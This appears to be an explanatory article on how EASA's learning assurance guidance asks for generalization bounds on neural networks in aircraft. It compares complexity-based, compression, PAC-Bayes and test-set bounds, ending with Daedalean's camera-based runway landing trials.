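# Statistical generalization bounds in EASA's learning assurance for neural networks

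## What EASA asks for and what a generalization bound states

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes the common safety rules for civil aviation in the European Union. Since 2019 it has been working out how to approve equipment that contains machine learning, which is software that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from instructions written by a programmer. The usual form is a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function gives mostly correct answers on a set of examples, such as camera images in which people have marked the runway.

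Developers can count how often a trained network errs on the images they have, but safety depends on how often it will err on new images in flight. A generalization bound is a mathematical statement that, with a given confidence, the error on new data exceeds the measured error by less than a given amount. EASA asks applicants (the companies that seek approval) for such bounds as part of learning assurance, its set of planned activities for showing that a component trained on data performs its intended function. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, quotes the agency's definition of learning assurance, under which a component must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance and have "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities".

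### Why a learned function does not fit the usual method

Developers of conventional avionics, the electronics aboard an aircraft, follow a software standard called ED-12C in Europe and DO-178C in the United States. They start with written requirements for what the aircraft must do and refine them until a programmer can code from them. They must trace every requirement to code and tests, and every piece of source code back to a requirement. Testers run the software against the requirements, then measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercised. Code that no test reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there. At the strictest level, testers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

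No step in this procedure involves estimating the probability that the software is wrong. Confidence comes from the discipline of the process and from an engineer's ability to read every link in the chain. In a slide on the gap in current certification, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the American and European bodies that write many of aviation's technical standards, list the approach's assumptions: engineering from knowledge, designs "done by humans for humans", and source code traceable to functional requirements.

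All of these links fail for a neural network. Nobody can define a runway in terms of pixels, so the intended behaviour is defined by the training images and their labels. Individual weights don't correspond to requirements. Coverage also loses its meaning, because the network carries out the same multiplications and additions on every image. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can give 100% coverage.

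Engineers can still test a neural network against requirements, but the tests prove less. With ordinary code, an engineer can argue that all altitudes between two thresholds pass through the same branch, so a few test values can represent the whole range. With a network, a correct answer on one image does not logically guarantee a correct answer on a slightly different one. The test images support conclusions about other images only as a sample supports conclusions about a population, so the assurance process now needs statistics, which it did not need before.

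### Assurance levels and failure rates

The rigour EASA requires of a developer depends on what happens if the component fails. EASA's certification specifications for large aeroplanes and the accompanying guidance grade failure conditions by severity and set a maximum average probability for each grade. The same grading determines the assurance level, which runs from A (strictest) to D.

| Severity | Typical effect | Probability per flight hour, below | Assurance level |
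|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | 1 in 10,000,000 | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | 1 in 1,000 | D |

The probabilities apply to failure conditions of whole systems. Hardware wears out at random, so engineers can give a pump or a sensor a failure rate. Software does not wear out, and a programming error is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever the triggering input occurs. Aviation therefore assigns software an assurance level instead of a failure rate.

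A trained network falls between the two. It is as deterministic as any other program, but it is expected to be wrong on some fraction of its inputs, and the safety assessment has to account for that fraction. For example, a vision network that processes ten images a second makes 36,000 predictions an hour. With an error rate of 1%, it gets about 360 of them wrong, and the system around it has to keep nearly all of those errors from becoming failures.

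According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only applications in which no machine-learning component carries level A or B, the two highest levels, and all such components were trained by offline supervised learning. Supervised learning uses examples labelled with the right answer, and offline means that training ends before the component flies. EASA also does not allow a lower level for the network merely because it is a small part of a larger system.

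### The two joint projects and the W-shaped process

EASA developed these ideas with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds autonomous flight control software. Their first joint project, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used a camera-based landing guidance system as its example. The partners published 104 pages of the resulting 135-page report. The report covered generalization in neural networks, proposed a development cycle and showed how a safety assessment might include a network. EASA called it a first major step towards defining learning assurance.

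The follow-up project, from July 2020 to May 2021, used a system that spots other aircraft in camera images. According to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the earlier work had considered performance guarantees without reference to any particular computer. The follow-up examined whether a guarantee still holds when the network is moved from the development machines to the processor in the aircraft, and how to detect inputs unlike those the network was developed for.

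EASA turned this work into guidance through a series of concept papers. It consulted the public from April to June 2021 and published *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* that December. Level 1 means AI that assists a human. EASA (2023) published a proposed second issue on 24 February 2023, and Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, dates the final Issue 02 to 6 March 2024. The second issue adds Level 2, in which humans and AI work as a team, and includes Daedalean's landing system among its worked examples.

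The W-shaped development cycle from the first project has remained throughout. Aerospace engineers usually draw development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left arm and verification going up the right. The W-shaped process adds a second V for data and learning. Cima and colleagues give its steps, which are roughly as follows.

1. Engineers write the requirements for the system and derive those for the machine-learning component. These include the operational design domain (ODD), the specified range of conditions in which the component has to work.
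2. In data management, the team collects, labels and processes the data and divides it into separate sets.
3. In learning process management, before any training, it fixes the performance metrics, the kinds of model to try, the strategy for choosing among them, and the hardware and software for training.
4. In model training, it trains candidates, compares them and repeats until one comes out best.
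5. In learning process verification, it evaluates that one model on test data, studies the failures and passes the results to the safety assessment.
6. In model implementation, it converts the model to run on the aircraft's hardware.
7. In inference model verification and integration, it checks that the converted model still performs as the trained one did and that it meets limits on execution time and memory. ("Inference" is the running of a finished model.)
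8. Independent reviewers check that the team used the data correctly throughout and that the data match the requirements, in completeness and in representativeness. A representative data set has the same distribution as the inputs met in operation; covering the same range is not enough.
9. Engineers verify the whole system against its requirements.

Of the data sets in step 2, the training set is used to determine the weights and the validation set to compare the candidates in step 4. The test set is withheld until step 5.

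Validation data cannot also serve as test data, because the selected model's validation score tends to understate its error rate. Suppose a team trains 50 candidates, all of which would err on exactly 2% of images in operation, and scores each on 1,000 validation images. Each candidate is expected to make 20 errors, but the counts vary by chance. If the candidates err on different images, the best of the 50 will show only about 11 errors, or 1.1%. If the team selects that model and evaluates it on a fresh test set, the measured error rate would be around 2%. Cima and colleagues found the first report's wording on this point somewhat misleading and corrected it. They state that the loop of training and validation must not touch the test set, and that a team that evaluates several models on the test set needs careful controls to avoid invalidating the generalization guarantee.

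### Error, gap, ε and δ

Let $f$ be a trained model, $x$ an input and $y$ the correct answer. Let $\ell(f(x), y)$ measure the error on one example; in the simplest case it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The developers have a data set $D$ of $n$ examples. The in-sample error is the model's average error on the data used to develop it:

$$E_{\text{in}}(f, D) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

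The out-of-sample error is the expected error on a new example from the operating distribution $P$, which describes how often each kind of input turns up in service:

$$E_{\text{out}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

The generalization gap is the difference, $E_{\text{out}}(f) - E_{\text{in}}(f, D)$. Developers can calculate $E_{\text{in}}$ exactly. They can never calculate $E_{\text{out}}$, since that would take every input the component will ever meet. A generalization bound limits the gap without anyone knowing $E_{\text{out}}$:

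$$\Pr_{D}\big[\,E_{\text{out}}(f) - E_{\text{in}}(f, D) < \varepsilon\,\big] > 1 - \delta$$

Here ε (epsilon) is the most by which the bound allows the in-sample error to understate the error in operation, in the same units as the error, and δ (delta) is the probability that the bound is false. For example, a runway detector that errs on 200 of its 20,000 development images has an in-sample error of 1%. If a theorem gives ε = 0.5 percentage points at δ = 1%, the developers can state with 99% confidence that the detector's error rate in operation is below 1.5%.

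The 99% is a probability over $D$, the random draw of the data. If a thousand companies each collected their own 20,000 images from the same distribution and trained their own detector, the gap would reach 0.5 points or more for fewer than ten of them, because their images happened to be easy or to miss something. The bound would hold for the rest, but no company could tell from its own data which group it was in.

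The chance that a prediction fails on an input from the operating distribution is $E_{\text{out}}$, not δ. In the example, $E_{\text{out}}$ may be anything up to 1.5% if the bound holds. Setting δ to one in a billion would make it nearly certain that the error rate is below some ordinary percentage, but it would not produce a detector that fails once in a billion hours. In the simplest bounds, those for a single fixed model and an independent sample, lowering δ from 1% to one in a billion only about doubles ε. Prediction errors are spread over many flights, but the data are drawn only once. If that draw was unlucky, every aircraft with the network aboard is affected for as long as the network stays in service.

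$E_{\text{out}}$ is also an average over everything the network sees in operation, so a bound on it can hold even if the network is unreliable in some conditions. Suppose haze affects 1% of the images and the network misses the runway in half of those. Haze then adds half a percentage point to the error rate, which could go unnoticed in an acceptable total, but a crew that flies into haze has an instrument that works only half the time.

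All of this assumes that $D$ comes from $P$. Cima and colleagues call it "an essential prerequisite" that the inputs in flight fit the distribution identified during development. The mathematical argument assumes this match and provides no way to test it.

### LM-04, LM-14 and their present status

Issue 02 of the concept paper contains two objectives on generalization. In LM-04, EASA asks the applicant to provide quantifiable generalization bounds before training, as part of learning process management (step 3 above). In LM-14, EASA asks the applicant to verify those bounds on the test data after training. Suppose a company commits to a generalization gap below 0.5 percentage points. After training, it finds an in-sample error of 1.0% and a test error of 1.3%. The observed gap of 0.3 points meets the commitment, if we ignore sampling noise in the test error. If the test error were 1.7%,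 the gap would be too large, and the company would have to re-examine its data or its model.

LM-04 is the harder of the two because the bound must be stated before training, when nobody knows which function will come out. It therefore has to cover every function that training might select. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), EASA acknowledges in its anticipated means of compliance for LM-04, the methods it expects to accept, that bounds from learning theory are typically too loose for large networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine extensive testing on varied and difficult data with theoretical analysis, and report that MLEAP, a European research project on machine-learning approval, is investigating practical ways to meet the objective.

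Neither objective is law. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02) offers "a first set of usable objectives" and states that it is not definitive or detailed guidance. The agency can still apply the objectives to an individual project through a Certification Review Item, a document in which the agency and the applicant settle a point that the existing rules leave open.

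EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. It would renumber the objectives and extend the guidance to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI and Level 3 (advanced automation). The draft splits LM-04 in two, as Christensen and colleagues set out. S-LM-06 covers the a priori part, the bound before training, and SU-LM-14 covers the a posteriori part, the evidence afterwards, along with the old LM-14. (The prefixes presumably mark the techniques an objective covers, S for supervised and U for unsupervised learning.) The a priori objective would remain, but an applicant could satisfy the a posteriori objective with strong evidence about the finished model even where theory has little to offer beforehand. Christensen and colleagues claim that their own method, which checks a network on every point of a discretized input space,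 can do this.

EASA is developing binding rules separately. It issued Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 on 10 November 2025 and took comments until 10 March 2026. Part B contains detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness (DS.AI) and acceptable means of compliance. EASA wrote the proposal in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The terms of reference for the rulemaking task make Issue 02 its basis, so the final rules will probably include some requirement on generalization, though not necessarily in the wording of LM-04 and LM-14. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the agency had not yet answered the comments in September 2026, and a further proposal was still to apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation.

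An industry standard would normally supply the detailed methods, as ED-12C does for software. A joint EUROCAE and SAE working group has been writing one for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The group's slides of August 2025 gave a target date of June 2026, while its page at EUROCAE gave 31 December 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June, still listed ED-324 as under development. The first release will cover only levels C and D because the group has not agreed on guidance for A and B.

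Bezzecchi and colleagues report that both EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) have reservations about the draft standard. EASA worries that it will come too late to support its rulemaking. The FAA objects that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the resulting model. It wants applicants to set requirements for several properties of the deployed system, including its expected error and a quantified level of confidence, and then to show that the system meets them. This is similar in aim to LM-14, but the FAA's list has no equivalent of LM-04's requirement for a bound before training.

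## Bounds computed from model complexity

To meet LM-04, a company needs a generalization bound before training, when it knows little more than how many examples it has and what kind of model it plans to train. It can use statistical learning theory, the mathematics of when learning from data works, to compute a complexity bound from those two facts. A complexity bound is a generalization bound that depends on the training data and on how many different functions the model family can represent. The model family is the set of all functions that one network design can produce as its weights vary.

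### Why the training error is too low

Suppose someone writes down a function before seeing any data. Its errors on $N$ independent examples behave like tosses of a biased coin, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far the average can mislead:

$$\Pr[\,E_{\text{out}} - E_{\text{in}} \ge \varepsilon\,] \le e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2N}$. With 20,000 images and δ = 1%, the gap is below 1.1 percentage points.

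This argument fails for a trained network, because training picks the function for its low error on the same data. Choosing the best of 50 equally good candidates made a 2% error rate look like 1.1%, and training chooses among far more candidates. At the extreme, a network could store every training image with its label and output "no runway" for everything else. Its in-sample error would be zero, but it would miss every runway in flight.

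The remedy is to ask for more: the average must not mislead for any function in the family. Suppose the family contains $M$ functions. Each has a chance of at most $e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$ of looking better than it is by ε or more, so the chance that at least one of them does is at most $M$ times as large. Solving again gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

This is a uniform bound. It holds for all $M$ functions at once, so it holds for whichever one training selects, however training works. At first, ε grows slowly with $M$ because it depends on the logarithm of $M$. With a million candidates and the same 20,000 images, ε rises only from 1.1 to 2.1 points.

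Neural networks have too many possible settings for this advantage to help. A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, and the formula then gives a gap below 2,350 percentage points. Error rates cannot exceed 100%, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it rules out no possible gap.

### VC dimension

Counting the settings of a model's weights overcounts, because many settings give the same answers. In the 1971 paper to which EASA traces its own formula, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis instead counted the different ways a family of models can label a given set of examples.

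Suppose a family of models has one adjustable number $t$ and answers "runway" whenever the average brightness of an image exceeds $t$. Although $t$ can take infinitely many values, the labels for 20,000 images depend only on where $t$ falls among their brightness values. The family can therefore label them in only 20,001 ways, out of $2^{20{,}000}$ conceivable ones.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a family is the largest number of suitably chosen examples that the family can label in every possible way. The brightness rule can give a single image either label. With two images, it cannot label the darker one a runway and the brighter one not a runway, so its VC dimension is 1. Straight lines that divide points in a plane have VC dimension 3. They can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but they cannot label any four points in all sixteen. For instance, no line separates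 one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other pair.

With $d$ such examples, where $d$ is the VC dimension, the family can fit any labels at all, including random ones, and a perfect score is no evidence of learning. Beyond $d$, the number of possible labellings stops doubling with each new example and grows more slowly, to at most $(eN/d)^d$. The proof of the bound then replaces the unknown $E_{\text{out}}$ with the error on an imagined second sample of $N$ examples. Only $2N$ examples now matter, and the argument for a finite family applies to their labellings. EASA's concept paper gives the result in this form:

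$$E_{\text{out}} - E_{\text{in}} < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

Peter Bartlett and colleagues proved that the VC dimension of networks with the usual activation functions grows roughly as the number of weights times the number of layers. A network with $d$ = 1,000,000 is therefore modest by the standards of computer vision. The table applies EASA's formula to this value, and the last column shows how long an aircraft would have to fly with a runway in view to collect the images. That column extends an estimate by Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) that collecting a million images would take 46 hours of flight at six images a second. Their estimate appears in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, a report that Daedalean wrote for the FAA.

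| Training examples | Gap below (percentage points) | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 83 | 46 hours |
| 100 million | 23 | 4,600 hours |
| 10 billion | 3 | 460,000 hours |
| 124 billion | 1 | 5.7 million hours |

Labelling the images is an even bigger problem. Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that 20 professional annotators would need about six weeks to label a million images. At that rate, they would need about 14,000 years to label 124 billion.

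EASA's formula gives a smaller gap than a common textbook version, which has an extra $d$ in the numerator and raises the gap at a million examples from 83 points to 130. Nearly the whole gap comes from the flexibility of the network. The confidence level hardly matters by comparison, because tightening δ from 1% to one in a billion adds 16 to a numerator that is already close to 700,000 in the first row of the table and larger in the others.

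Better mathematics could not tighten these bounds much while they depend only on the model family and the number of training examples. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image-recognition networks on photographs with randomly assigned labels, and the networks learned those labels almost perfectly. Such a network's accuracy on new images is no better than chance, so with ten classes the gap between its training accuracy and its accuracy on new images is about 90 percentage points. The same designs generalize well when trained on correct labels. A bound based on only those two inputs has to cover both cases, so it has to allow for the 90-point gap.

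### EASA's verdict and the 2020 press statement

Section 5.3 of the 2020 joint report by EASA and Daedalean reviewed this theory, and Balduzzi and colleagues summarize the outcome. Networks generalize very well in practice, although they usually have more parameters than training examples, which would suggest that they memorize. Classical VC-type bounds "will usually result in vacuous statements" because they either require too much data or allow a gap larger than the highest possible error. Drawing on the 2020 report, EASA acknowledged that such bounds are too loose for large networks and added that tightening them would take "an unreasonable amount of training data". The agency did not rule out that applicants might use sharper bounds in the foreseeable future, but meanwhile pointed them to bounds from held-out test data.

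The 2020 press statement on the report was more optimistic. According to the statement, reprinted in Airscope's *EASA and Daedalean Created Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020), the project's calculations had demonstrated "the feasibility of guaranteeing safety" for neural networks, to whatever degree their use on the aircraft requires. In its own notice, EASA said more cautiously that the project had addressed the challenges under certain assumptions and for one specific use case.

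The optimistic statement and the sober verdict can both be right only if the guarantee comes from something other than model complexity. Daedalean's later work fits that reading. Balduzzi and colleagues recommend taking the actual performance figures from test data and keeping complexity bounds as a supplementary check, which might reveal that a network is overfitting or needlessly complex. They compare the two methods to testing and static analysis in ordinary software, and would use both even if complexity bounds became tight. Daedalean had helped bring generalization bounds into EASA's guidance, but when it showed the FAA how its method worked on its own landing system, it calculated only the bounds from evaluation data, citing lack of time.

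EASA expects objective LM-04 to be harder to meet with unsupervised learning, in which the training examples have no labels. This is one reason it is limiting components trained this way to the lowest assurance level for now.

### Compression

Tighter bounds need more information than the model family and the number of examples, and the trained network is one source of it. If the network is simple, meaning that a short description reproduces its behaviour, it belongs to a much smaller family than its number of weights suggests.

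EASA refers applicants to a 2018 paper by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues that develops this idea. They observed that the later layers of a trained network damped noise injected into an earlier one. Such a network does not depend on the exact values of its weights, so they could replace it with one described by far fewer numbers. They then computed the bound by counting only the functions that this shorter description can express.

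The formula for a finite family shows how much a network must be compressed for the bound to be useful. A description of $b$ bits can distinguish $2^b$ functions, so $\ln M$ is about $0.69\,b$. With a million training images and δ = 1%, a gap below one percentage point requires a description of at most about 280 bits, which is less than nine 32-bit weights. If the compressed network makes no mistakes on the training images, a sharper formula applies and allows about 14,400 bits, or 450 weights. Both limits are far below the size of a network that can find a runway.

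Experiments on real networks are consistent with this. Balduzzi and colleagues cite 2019 work by Wenda Zhou and colleagues on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The bound guaranteed an accuracy of just over 5%, while the measured accuracy was 65%. Blind guessing would give 0.1%, so the bound is not vacuous. It was an achievement for the theory, but it is useless for a safety assessment.

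The guarantee also covers only the compressed network, not the original. This may be less of a drawback in avionics than elsewhere because, as Balduzzi and colleagues note, engineers may compress the network anyway to run it on the aircraft's computer. They would have to fly the exact version that the bound covers.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the single trained network with a probability distribution over weights. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the theory's name for a statement with an ε and a δ.) Before seeing the data, the developers fix a distribution $P$, called the prior. Training produces another distribution $Q$. A randomized network then draws fresh weights from $Q$ for each prediction, and its error satisfies, with probability above 1 − δ,

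$$E_{\text{out}}(Q) - E_{\text{in}}(Q) \le \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

The term $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the distribution away from the prior. It replaces $\ln M$. If $P$ spreads its probability evenly over $M$ functions and $Q$ puts all of it on one of them, the divergence is exactly $\ln M$. If the network still works when its weights vary a little, $Q$ can stay broad and the divergence is much smaller.

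In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this approach to get the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. They trained the networks on 55,000 images to distinguish handwritten digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. For one network the divergence was about 5,000, which gives a gap of 21 percentage points in the formula above. Using a sharper variant, they obtained bounds on the error rate of 16% to 22% across their networks. The error on held-out images was about 3%. The bounds were a major improvement on VC bounds, but they were still at least five times the held-out error on an easy problem.

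Later researchers closed most of that distance. In 2021, María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained "self-certified" networks by minimizing the PAC-Bayes bound directly, so that training gives each network its own certificate, an upper bound on its error. The certificates were about 1.5% for recognizing all ten digits and about 17% for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Both were close to the errors on test images.

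Most of this improvement came from training the prior on one part of the training set and calculating the bound on the rest. If the prior is already a good network, $Q$ can stay close to it, and the divergence is almost zero. The remaining examples then serve much the same purpose as a test set. In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues combined PAC-Bayes with compression on ImageNet and obtained an error bound of about 94% with a prior fixed in advance, against about 41% with a prior learned from data.

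These methods also fit LM-04 poorly. Developers can calculate a VC bound before training, but they need the finished network to calculate a compression or PAC-Bayes bound. A company could commit to a method and a target in advance, but it would find out only afterwards whether the network meets the target. EASA's 2026 draft at least accommodates such results, because it has separate objectives for evidence before and after training.

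Formal verification, another source of information, uses mathematical proof to show that a network behaves correctly for every input in some region. Thomas Walker and Alessio Lomuscio combined it with PAC bounds in 2024. If a proof covers a share $p$ of the inputs the network receives in operation, all errors lie in the remaining share, so multiplying a bound on the error rate there by $1 - p$ gives a bound for all inputs. With $p$ = 30%, a bound of 10% on the unverified inputs becomes 7% overall.

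It is difficult to make $p$ large and to know its value. Proofs for image networks typically cover slight changes to the pixels of one particular image, and the next image from the camera will almost certainly fall outside every region the proofs cover. EASA's concept paper describes formal methods as currently limited to local evaluations. The method is more promising for networks with a few numerical inputs, where proofs can cover much of the input space.

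### What MLEAP found

EASA left the details of LM-04 and LM-14 to MLEAP, the research project on machine-learning approval. According to EASA slides (2024), the European Union funded the project with €1.475 million from May 2022 to May 2024. The partners were Airbus Protect, a risk-management subsidiary of Airbus; LNE, the French national metrology and testing laboratory; and Numalis, a software company specializing in formal analysis of neural networks.

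The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) updates the 2020 report's classification of bounds and tests some of them. It starts with tiny models on small public data sets, then moves to three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' instructions, detecting dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding drone collisions with ACAS Xu, a system in which neural networks reproduce the contents of large lookup tables.

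The bounds varied by architecture, so results for one method did not carry over easily. They could be precise for moderately sized networks, but the MLEAP Consortium calls the bounds computed for deep networks "inconclusive". It also warns that some norm-based measures, which use the size of the weights instead of their number to measure complexity, correlate negatively with generalization. An engineer who used such a measure to choose between two networks would tend to pick the one that generalizes worse.

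A rough calculation makes the split between moderate and deep networks plausible. The ACAS Xu networks that researchers usually study have about 13,000 weights each. If we take that number as the VC dimension, which is again generous, 100 million examples give a gap below 3.5 points. A computer can generate that many examples from a lookup table without any flying or labelling. But a bound is needed least in this case, because developers can compare the network with the table entry by entry. The bounds fail for camera images, where developers have no such table.

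MLEAP therefore recommends combining generalization bounds with other evidence. Its proposed development process keeps the bounds as one of the inputs before training and one of the checks afterwards, but the consortium notes that they rest on assumptions about data quality. The supporting evidence would come from statistical hypothesis tests, simulation of different scenarios, error analysis, and conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The consortium also asks what a target of, say, 95% accuracy means for safety if nobody has examined how the other 5% of cases are distributed. This advice is sensible, but it does not supply the number needed for LM-04 when the model is a deep network.

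### Checking a vacuous bound on test data

The same problem affects LM-14, the objective of verifying the bound on test data. Suppose a company trains the network from the table above on a million images and reports a gap below 83 points under LM-04. The in-sample error is 1%, so the bound puts the error in operation below 84%. A test error of 1.3% would satisfy this bound, but so would 10%, or even the 50% expected from a runway detector that guesses at random. The network can hardly fail this check, so passing it is no evidence that the network is any good.

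Comparing the measured gap with a tight bound would be a useful test of the theorem's assumptions. If the gap on a large test set exceeded a bound with δ = 1%, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation. The company would have reason to suspect that its training and test images came from different distributions, or that it had counted thousands of nearly identical video frames as independent examples. A vacuous bound is no use for this test because the gap can never exceed it.

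A company could get a check that is able to fail by committing to a gap of, say, 0.5 points, based on experience with similar networks. That would be a useful prediction, but it would have no theorem behind it and no δ. EASA's anticipated means of compliance for LM-14 calls for applicants to record evidence that their bounds are valid, but it sets no limit on how loose a bound may be, so on paper 83 points would be as acceptable as 0.5. According to EASA's slides on MLEAP, applicants may also use the guarantees from LM-04 to support the safety assessment, but a bound of 83 points would be too loose for that. The assessment would then have to rely on the performance measured on the test set, which applicants feed into it under a separate objective, LM-09.

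## Bounds from test data and the step to a failure rate

A bound from test data is far tighter than one from model complexity because the network is fixed before it is tested, and training doesn't use the test images. The bound therefore has to cover only one function instead of every function that training might have produced. For the same test set, the margin is the same for a network with a billion weights as for the brightness rule with its single threshold.

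### The margin for one finished network

Score each wrong answer on $n$ test images as 1 and each right answer as 0, and let $E_{\text{test}}$ be the average. Let $Z_i = E_{\text{out}} - \ell_i$, where $\ell_i$ is the score on image $i$. If the average of the $Z_i$ is positive, the network looks better than it is. Each $Z_i$ has mean zero and ranges over an interval of length 1. For any $s > 0$, Markov's inequality gives

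$$\Pr\Big[\tfrac{1}{n}\sum Z_i \ge \varepsilon\Big] \le e^{-sn\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{s\sum Z_i}\big] = e^{-sn\varepsilon}\prod \mathbb{E}\big[e^{sZ_i}\big] \le e^{n(s^2/8 - s\varepsilon)}$$

The middle step, which splits the expectation into a product, requires independent images. The last step uses Hoeffding's lemma, which limits each factor to $e^{s^2/8}$. Choosing $s = 4\varepsilon$ makes the right-hand side as small as possible and gives Hoeffding's inequality. As before, it follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

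$$E_{\text{out}} < E_{\text{test}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 images and δ = 1%, the margin is 1.5 percentage points. A network that gets 100 of those images wrong therefore has an error rate below 2.5% in operation, with 99% confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

Hoeffding's margin is wide enough for a network that is wrong half the time, the case in which error counts vary most. Counts of rare errors vary less, so an exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives a tighter upper bound on the same network's error rate, about 1.26%.

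### Choosing among models and reusing the test set

If a team compares several models on the same held-out data, the margin has to grow. Kenji Kawaguchi, Leslie Pack Kaelbling and Yoshua Bengio give a suitable bound in *Generalization in Deep Learning*, which Balduzzi and colleagues cite. For $k$ models and $n$ held-out examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the models satisfies

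$$E_{\text{out}} \le E_{\text{val}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\gamma^2\ln(k/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{2C\ln(k/\delta)}{3n}$$

Here $E_{\text{val}}$ is the model's average error on the held-out data, γ² is an upper limit on the variance of the error on a single example, and $C$ is the most that such an error can differ from its mean. For right-or-wrong scoring, $C$ = 1 and γ² is at most 1/4. With 10,000 images and δ = 1%, the margin is then 2.1 percentage points for 50 models and 3.7 for a billion. If the team can justify a variance limit of 0.01, the margin for 50 models falls to 0.5 percentage points. But a variance that low implies an error rate of about 1%, which is what the team is trying to establish, so the team needs independent grounds for the limit.

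The formula applies only if the team fixes the $k$ models before it sees any results on these data. If it uses one model's score to design the next, $k$ has to include every model that any possible score could have led to. Suppose a team tests 20 models in turn on 10,000 images and learns only whether each one passed. The results could have led to about a million models ($2^{20}$), and Hoeffding's margin, with $\ln(k/\delta)$ in place of $\ln(1/\delta)$, is 3.0 percentage points. If the team learns the exact number of errors each time, the margin is 9.5 points. These are worst cases, and a real team would probably need a smaller margin, but it can't measure how much smaller from the same data. If developers study the misclassified images themselves, they learn too much for this kind of counting to give a useful bound.

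Balduzzi and colleagues write that a different team would ideally build the test set from the written requirements, which would also show whether the requirements describe the operating conditions clearly. Daedalean sets some recordings aside as test data straight after a collection flight and leaves them unlabelled until final verification.

### Rare failures

Suppose a component fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent trials. The chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$, which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/n$. So $n$ trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. If the component processes 10,000 images without a failure, the limit is about 0.03%.

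To show a rate below one in a billion, a company would need 3 billion trials without a failure, or 4.7 billion if one trial fails. If each trial is a flight hour, a thousand aircraft would have to fly around the clock for about 340 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument about conventional software in 1993. The limit comes from the sample size, so better learning theory can't remove it. Major failure conditions have a target of 1 in 100,000, which requires 300,000 hours. A hundred aircraft could fly that in about four months.

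Test sets measure errors per image, while the targets are failures per flight hour. A landing camera that takes six images a second records 540 images during a 90-second approach. If each flight hour contained one approach and every error caused a failure, the target of one failure per 100,000 flight hours would allow one error in 54 million images. Demonstrating this rate would take 162 million independent images without an error. A practical safety case must therefore show that isolated errors rarely cause a failure.

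### The runway landing system

Daedalean's project with the FAA is the most detailed public attempt at such a case. Its landing system uses a single forward-looking camera to guide small aircraft in daylight and good visibility, between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles from the runway. A first neural network finds the runway in the image, and conventional tracking software follows it from image to image. A second network receives a small crop around the runway and estimates six numbers that describe the runway's outline. Ordinary code calculates the aircraft's position from these numbers and the runway's width, which comes from a database. A Kalman filter then combines each new position with a prediction from the aircraft's previous motion, giving less weight to whichever is more uncertain.

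On 31 March 2021 the team demonstrated a prototype in Florida, with FAA staff aboard a Cessna 182. Balduzzi and colleagues report two flights and eighteen approaches and conclude that the system performed well. It gave useful guidance on some runways that were absent from the training data. It also failed in several ways:

- In two approaches to an airport with parallel runways, it could not settle on the right one. It recognized its own high uncertainty and gave no guidance.
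- During abrupt manoeuvres it lost the runway for a few seconds, because the onboard computer could run the first network only every 1.4 seconds.
- Between airports it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway.
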